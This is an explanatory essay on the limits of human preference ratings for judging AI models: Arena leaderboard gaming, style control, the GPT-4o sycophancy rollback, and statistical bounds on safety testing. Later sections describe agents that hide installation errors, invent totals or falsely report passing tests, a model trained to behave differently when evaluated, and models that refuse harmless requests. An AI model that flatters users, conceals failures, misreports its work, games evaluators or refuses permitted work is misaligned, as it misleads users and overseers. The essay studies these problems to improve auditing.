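The fragile rankings all have a very small gap at the top. Careless voting can't be the whole explanation, because rankings based on basketball results are almost as fragile and involve no votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. But its ranking is also fairly robust with a language model as the judge, so the questions, or a wider gap between its top two models, probably matter more than the experts.

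The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about close rankings, but it doesn't show that two bad votes could move a poor model to the top. An auditor should treat the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as tied but can still be confident that either is better liked than a model rated 200 points lower.

Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, but not many. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. Another found that randomizing 10% of votes could move models by up to five places.

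### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can also influence their scores without manipulating the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. If a developer then releases only the version with the highest score, part of that score is due to luck.

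Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models in Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation implies a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena says the gain is around 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary.

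A simple calculation supports Arena on the part of the score inflation that comes from luck alone. If models are evenly matched, a score based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ Elo points, or 6 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 such scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would look about 22 points better than it is. That lead implies a 53% win rate against an identical model, which is enough to change places on a crowded leaderboard but not to make a weak model look strong.

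Real versions differ, however, and most of the gain probably comes from choosing between them. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Choosing the better one is best-of-n sampling again, applied to whole models instead of single answers. Arena regards this selection as a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. But it is a problem for anyone using the score to audit a model, because the developer has selected for whatever Arena's voters like, including any errors they fail to notice.

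Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

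Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the study's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena has its reputation to protect. Arena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test several versions. In its first, short reply, it said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that this doesn't address the main point, which is that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

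Arena has since changed its rules. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for lucky early scores because they play no part in choosing the model, but a model selected or trained to suit Arena's voters keeps that advantage.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of its Maverick model entered Arena in second place. Users who tried Maverick had a different version, and *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that they were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and released more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons for people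 to inspect. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to TechCrunch.

According to Surge AI, someone who asked the customized version for the time got bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of an answer. That example may be unrepresentative, and a high score does mean that many voters liked what they saw. But the two versions shared a name and a developer, and one did far better with the same public. A customer could have learned very little about the other version's quality or safety from evidence about the customized one. An auditor has to confirm that the model people rated is the one the developer offers, including its hidden instructions.

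### Style control

Complaints that Arena rewards showy answers are older than Maverick. In August 2024 its researchers responded with a method called style control, which they described in a blog post, *Does Style Matter?*. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, in standard deviations. The original features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The analyst estimates each $\gamma_k$ and the models' scores $\theta$ together from the votes. A model that wins mainly because it writes longer answers then gets a lower $\theta$, since the length term accounts for those wins.

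Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the next largest, which was for lists. If two models are otherwise equal and one gives an answer that is one standard deviation longer, the longer answer's odds of winning are $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28 to 1, which is equivalent to a 56% win rate or about 43 Elo points. With style control, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

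Like other corrections for length, the adjustment can penalise useful detail, and its designers acknowledge that longer answers may also be better ones. It can also leave a model with too much credit, because a model can please voters in ways that the formula doesn't measure. The original version doesn't correct for a confident tone or for agreement with the user, both of which were associated with more votes in the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

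Style control also does not correct for errors that voters overlook. If a false answer and a true one have the same length and layout, every $z_k$ is zero and the vote counts the same as it would without style control.

### Refusals and citations

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch examined how users vote on refusals. He trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those in which a model lacked the ability or information to help, and applied it to nearly 50,000 pairs of Arena answers. Users chose ethical refusals about a quarter as often as ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those about something illegal, and for refusals that were longer and addressed the request in detail. Language models acting as judges penalized refusals less than users did.

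Some of this penalty is deserved, since models do refuse harmless requests. The smaller penalty for sensitive requests suggests that voters accept some refusals as reasonable. But a developer who wants to climb the leaderboard still has an incentive to refuse less often, even when refusing is right. Anthropic found the same conflict when it trained models only to be helpful, and here nobody collects a separate vote on harm.

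*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. Answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. This is a correlation, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways, but the most natural explanation is that voters notice citations without opening them. Similarly, Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work.

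An experiment by Ding and colleagues, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), supports this explanation. They showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Paid raters would probably do better if they were told to open the links and had enough time, but telling them may not be enough if they have only a few minutes.

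*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical queries. This goes too far, because accuracy also helps an answer win, and Arena's votes did favour the models preferred by experts who checked the facts. But the claim does fit citations that users don't read, which make an answer more persuasive.

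### Users whose standards rise

Users also judge the same model more harshly over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* follows 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

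New, fussier visitors explain at most part of the rise, because it also appeared among votes from the same network address. The researchers treat each address as one voter, although several people may share it. The rise persisted when they controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the requests. They couldn't read the prompts or answers, so subtler changes in what people asked could still have contributed.

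Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Users still compared answers the same way, but their standard for a good enough answer had risen, probably because they had become used to better models. Crowd workers who use chatbots outside work could change in the same way, though nobody has tested this on paid raters.

A developer who tracks the share of thumbs-down votes over a year could therefore conclude that an unchanged product is getting worse. She could also release an improvement and see no change in the ratings. On Arena, the average model of August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The researchers propose keeping some old models in the test as a reference. When they subtracted the trend in votes on other models, the average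 monthly rise for a model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case in which positive user feedback led a developer to release a worse product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, in a more detailed post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

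The updated model flattered people. More seriously, according to OpenAI's second post, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a training reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote that such votes are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user votes probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers. It published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the votes may have contributed more or less than this assessment suggests.

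Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns. In the second post, OpenAI calls this the wrong decision.

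In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, citing OpenAI employees, wrote that the chosen version had won the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. According to their sources, the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with exaggerated language. If that is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI suggested in its posts.

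The users' approval may not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people rated a more flattering bot slightly lower. OpenAI's users were judging a bundle of changes, and may have liked the better memory or fresher information enough to outweigh the flattery. An A/B test of the whole update can't separate the effects of these changes. Praise that is pleasant in one conversation may also become tiresome or harmful over many. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

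People who vote on a single answer also have little chance to notice sycophancy, because voting doesn't require them to test the model or compare answers. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. The users who detected sycophancy had often given the model a business idea they knew was bad, asked the same question in two ways, or taken the same prompt to a competitor.

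The outcry that led OpenAI to withdraw the update was not a representative survey either. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirming answers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the April update was bad for people, but that was a judgment about their interests that counting votes could not have settled.

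In its second post, OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try models earlier. These changes reduce the influence of user ratings without abandoning them, which seems right given that the testers' vague impression turned out to be the better guide.

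### How developers use ratings now

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025, reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. The scores directly measure behaviour that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had missed. But because they are now also a training target, a model could learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring detects while still telling people what they want to hear.

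The same document also describes a much narrower use of human comparisons. OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to pose as users planning violent attacks and compare the answers of two anonymous models. They judged GPT-5's reasoning model safer than its predecessor, o3, 65% of the time. These raters had relevant knowledge, were looking for danger, and answered a question about safety, but their comparisons don't show how safe either model is.

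Developers still pay for the general public's opinions. Arena earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and in January 2026 it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report from October. Arena therefore depends on companies whose models it ranks. This is a good reason to open the votes, and not just the rankings, to outside checks, though it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

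Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena's results and those of ArenaHard, which uses an automated judge. ArenaHard can therefore predict some of what Arena's users will prefer without collecting new votes, but its judge may miss the same flaws that users miss.

Arena's newest ranking, an alignment category added in October 2026, is closer to what a safety audit examines. According to UA.News, it covers unauthorized actions, statements falsely attributed to a source, and false claims of having completed a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

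An ordinary preference vote would often miss these faults. If an agent asked to fix a program reports that all the tests now pass, the user may well give it a thumbs-up without finding out that it never ran them. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare a record of what the agent did with what it reported. Even then, an auditor can't tell from a ranking how often the leading model takes unauthorized actions or how serious they are. She would need the number of violations, the number of tasks, and a description of the worst cases.

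## What theory says ratings can show about safety and intent

A good rating supports a claim about a model only if good ratings are more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Similarly, a fever is evidence of flu only because people with flu have fevers more often than people without it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests by dividing the probability of a result if the model is risky by its probability if the model is acceptable. If this ratio is 1, the result is not evidence either way.

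Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be well-intentioned or merely seeking approval, and that raters would pass 95% of the answers from either kind of model. When an answer passes, she multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.95, so they stay even. A thousand more ratings would give her a more precise pass rate but wouldn't help her tell which kind of model she has.

She would learn more from a test on which the two models behave differently. Say she asks for feedback on a business plan with a fatal flaw. The well-intentioned model would point out the flaw 95% of the time, and the approval-seeker 40%. If the model points it out, the odds become 95 to 40, or about a 70% chance that it is well-intentioned. If it doesn't, the odds are 5 to 60, and the chance falls to 8%. She has to check herself whether the answer mentions the flaw, since raters may prefer one that doesn't.

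### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose raters judge 3,000 answers picked at random from ordinary use and find nothing dangerous. If a share $p$ of answers is dangerous, the chance of a clean sample of $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If raters find no dangerous answers in a random sample of 3,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 1 in 1,000. Doctors know this shortcut, which divides three by the sample size, as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from the medical literature to report such a bound for complications that haven't happened yet. If a model answers a million requests a day, a bound of 1 in 1,000 still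 allows for up to about 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance that 3,000 answers contain none | Clean answers needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses this arithmetic partly to defend safety tests, since a few hundred prompts are enough to rule out a common fault. But the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, far too few to rule out rare faults.

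To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, an auditor would need about three million answers without a failure. At three minutes per answer and £13 an hour, rating them would cost about £2 million, which a large developer could afford. The harder problem is that raters working that quickly might miss failures.

If the sample does contain a dangerous answer, the average will hardly show it. Suppose answers average 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and one in 1,000 is dangerous and gets a 1. The dangerous answers lower the average by 0.0045 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, the average of 3,000 scores has a random error of about 0.026, nearly six times as large. In pairwise comparisons, the same failures would lower the model's rating by at most about 0.7 Elo points.

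An auditor should therefore count dangerous answers separately. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that readers can interpret a count only if they know how the evaluator drew the sample and what behaviour she counted. For example, according to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives four prompts out of 328 for which the model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful.

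### Missed failures and ordinary prompts

The calculations so far assume that raters notice every dangerous answer. Suppose they notice only a fifth, roughly the share of factual errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers caught. A report of no dangerous answers among 3,000 then limits the rate of noticeable failures to 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be as high as 1 in 200. If the auditor doesn't know what share of failures her raters miss, she can't calculate a bound on the true rate. She could estimate that share by planting some dangerous answers among the ordinary ones.

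A random sample of ordinary requests also contains few that test the model's safety. If one request in 1,000 is about mixing cleaning products, 3,000 requests will include about three. Good answers to all three would show only, at the same 95% level, that the model gives dangerous advice on at most 63% of such requests.

Test designers get around this by writing dangerous requests themselves, but then the sample no longer represents ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how close the test prompts are to what attackers write.

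Test prompts also tend to come in families of similar prompts. If a designer writes 25 versions of each of 120 templates, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the resulting 3,000 prompts are only about as informative as 880 independent ones.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can see a whole essay, but much of an AI agent's work is hidden from her. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a developer trains an AI on ratings from people who see only part of its work. In the paper's mathematical model, the rater forms a belief about what she can't see and picks the attempt she expects to be better, so training rewards work for how good it looks to her.

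In one example, an agent has to install the software for a graphics card, including a toolkit called CUDA, whose installation may fail. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. It can also skip CUDA altogether. The rater reads only the log, and if it doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

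Suppose, to illustrate the incentive to hide errors with invented values, that a working installation is worth 10 to the user, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −7, because the user will waste time finding out what went wrong. If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows errors is worth 2.5 on average and one that hides them 1.5. But if the rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, and otherwise means the installation was skipped, she values the log at −0.7 and the agent that hides errors at 4.65. She will keep rewarding that agent unless she thinks a silent log means a hidden failure at least 71% of the time.

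Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but a rater who distrusts silence pushes the agent to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call the earlier problem deceptive inflation and this one overjustification, which they compare to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaving no time to plan the next steps.

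They prove that if the best-looking behaviour isn't the best behaviour, an agent trained to look as good as possible must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log. It doesn't show how often real agents have these faults, and "deceptive" here doesn't imply anything about the agent's motives.

Knowing what raters believe doesn't always solve the problem. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so a developer can't learn from any number of ratings how much the user minds that practice. Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the rater's beliefs in four small simulations, and in three of them the agent learned the best behaviour. In practice, a developer would have to estimate those beliefs, which may differ between raters.

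The problem gets worse with longer tasks. Suppose two agents each read batches of 4,000 invoices and report the total owed, and each gets stuck on 20% of batches. One admits it, and the other makes up a plausible total. Raters who see only the final report will approve 80% of the first agent's work and 100% of the second's. A full record of each agent's steps may exist, but nobody will read thousands of lines to give one rating. An auditor should recalculate a few totals before asking anyone whether the reports are helpful.

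Lang and colleagues deliberately use a model in which what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent says about it. Agents that write their own progress reports have another way to look better than they are, which the model leaves out.

### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

Raters often disagree, and most datasets don't record why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as her income or how she understood the instructions. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to such choices, pooled across raters, rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

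The winner under this rule may not be the answer most people would choose. Suppose the question about bathroom mould has three safe answers: a bare recipe, the same recipe with a one-line warning, and a page of safety advice. Sixty percent of the raters rank the bare recipe first, then the short warning, then the page. The other 40% rank the short warning first, then the page, then the bare recipe.

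| Answer | Preferred to bare recipe | Preferred to short warning | Preferred to page of advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recipe | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Page of advice | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these votes put the short warning about 53 Elo points ahead of the bare recipe, although most raters would choose the bare recipe. That lead implies that the short warning wins 58% of the time, but it actually wins 40%. Including the page of advice reverses the order of the other two answers, even though it is nobody's favourite. Without it, the bare recipe would lead by 70 points.

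The result may be good here, since everybody finds the short warning acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. But an auditor who concludes that raters preferred the short warning would be wrong about most of them.

The theorem assumes that raters cast unlimited votes and compare every pair of answers equally often. How a developer assigns the work can also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF does follow the majority's choice between two answers if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

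Pooled votes also leave out how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information inconveniences 80% of customers by one point and benefits the other 20% by 50 points. The average gain is 9.2 points, but 80% of raters vote against including it. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. A safety warning can likewise be a slight nuisance to most readers and very important to a few.

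One remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, where the hidden context is whether a worker was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested preference models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard preference model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreaks. Estimating a range and judging each answer by its low end reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the standard model's. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of jailbreaks, which shows the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had found.

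### Approval and intent

Even perfect raters who saw everything a model did would not see why it did it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a question of what data can identify. If two models with different aims would produce the same results on a test, those results can't distinguish them, so a pass rules out only models that would have failed.

Models that earn the same helpfulness ratings could differ considerably in intent. One might be trying to help, another to win approval, and a third might have no consistent aim, only habits that raters have rewarded. All three could write the same courteous reply to a customer whose parcel is late, but they might behave differently when the customer can't check the answer or when nobody is rating it.

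To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama to follow its rules when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt didn't. Models can often detect an evaluation, although *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same even when their output mentions being tested.

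This argument doesn't show that hidden aims are likely. It applies to any test of behaviour, including tests of people, who also have motives that nobody can observe directly. An auditor may have good reasons, perhaps from how the developer trained the model, to think that the model isn't just seeking approval. She can still think so after the model gets high ratings, but the ratings don't give her any more reason to.

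Misleading answers don't establish a bad motive either. Wen and colleagues' models could have acquired their persuasive habits simply because training rewarded them.

### Harm beyond the single answer

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that raters often judge the wrong thing. They take a "sociotechnical" view, considering a model together with the people and institutions that use it. Raters judge examples out of context, "in the lab", but many of the harms researchers have documented arise from how an organization uses a system.

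Suppose a company has a model write 10,000 job references. Each one is polite and accurate, but the model tends to call the women conscientious and the men brilliant. A rater who reads one reference has no reason to object, and more time or a better education wouldn't help her. Somebody has to compare thousands of references to see the pattern, and study how employers use them to learn its effect.

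Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that Anthropic left its crowd workers to define harm, although Askell and colleagues had written that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. They add that values change, so ratings record at best what some people thought at one time.

Even refusals can do harm. A model that declines to tell a story about a trans person may reinforce the idea that the subject is suspect. A rater who thinks of harm as offensive or dangerous text could easily mark that refusal as harmless.

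The researchers want evaluators to judge outcomes instead of outputs, and cite hindsight feedback as a step in that direction. They want developers to negotiate safety requirements with the people affected and revise them as conditions change. They also think the field should stop relying on very large general-purpose models and build smaller ones for limited purposes, because nobody can specify what safe behaviour means for a system that people use for everything.

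The argument about context is convincing, and it limits what any rating of a single answer can show. The flaws of ratings are not enough to support the case against general-purpose models, because a small model that only writes job references could have the same bias. Vague criteria are also easier to fix than the paper suggests. OpenAI gave its contractors written rules for conflicts between helpfulness and harm, so critics can at least identify the rules they disagree with. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback has improved models in various ways, but they object to treating it as sufficient for safety.

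### What ratings can reveal and refute

Much of what an auditor wants to know is ordinary, such as whether a model understood a request, and doesn't involve rare dangers or hidden motives. Suppose a teacher asks for a quiz about Mercury, meaning the planet, and gets one about the metal. A chemist could check every question and find no mistake, but the teacher is the best judge of whether the model understood her, and she sees at once that it didn't.

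Ratings can also reveal needless refusals. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mention the question "how do I kill a Linux process", which only means stopping a program. A fact-checker would find no false statement in a refusal, but the person who asked will give it a low rating. Faults like these are visible in the text and often common, so a small sample is enough to find them. If a model misunderstands 5% of requests, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 99% chance of including at least one misunderstanding.

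Ratings can also show that a claim is false even when they could never prove it true. Suppose a developer says that its model gives people what they asked for at least 90% of the time. An auditor picks 200 requests at random and asks the people who made them to judge the answers, and they approve 150. If the claim were true, the chance of a result that low would be far below one in a million. If they had approved 190, the result would have been consistent with the claim but wouldn't have proved it, because they might have missed errors or been happy with answers that did them no good.

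One confirmed failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model never gives dangerous advice. Kaur points out that a reproducible failure shows the model is capable of giving such advice, and no number of clean answers can rule that out. Kaur also says that when harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. An auditor testing for a harm rate of 1% expects about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one suggests that the true rate is lower.

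A low rating still needs checking, because the rater may have disliked a proper refusal or a correct answer that she didn't want to hear. It also doesn't disprove the claim that a model intends to help, since a model can try to help and fail.

In theory, pooled ratings are most trustworthy for obvious faults that everyone dislikes. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the Borda theorem to prove that if every group of raters prefers the same one of two answers, the pooled scores preserve that order. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if raters differ only by random noise that affects all answers alike, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

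### What other audit methods add

Red-teaming searches for dangerous cases rather than waiting for them to turn up in a sample of ordinary use. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail to break a model, the odds that it is acceptable rise ninefold. An auditor using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers for the same evidence, if an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000.

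But if the attackers also break 85% of acceptable models, their failure to break a model raises the odds that it is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the same attackers break both known unsafe models and acceptable ones. She should also count an attack as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the attacker bases each prompt on the last reply. Someone still has to recognize a harmful answer when the attack succeeds.

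With fact-checking, raters don't need to know the subject. A chemist would spot the danger in the bleach-and-vinegar recipe that a crowd worker had marked as helpful. Similarly, an auditor can check an agent's files and logs instead of relying on the part of the work that raters saw. Neither method adds dangerous cases to the sample. A chemist who reads 3,000 ordinary answers may find only three about cleaning products. She also can't tell from a false statement why the model made it.

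Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help distinguish models that behave alike in tests. Santos-Grueiro argues that distinguishing them requires information beyond their inputs and outputs. Evidence from interpretability has to pass the same diagnostic test as a rating. Suppose a method flags 80% of models trained to seek approval and 10% of other models. When it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model isn't seeking approval rise by a factor of 4.5. To rely on that figure, an auditor has to assume that a motive that arose by accident looks the same inside a model as one that researchers deliberately trained into it.
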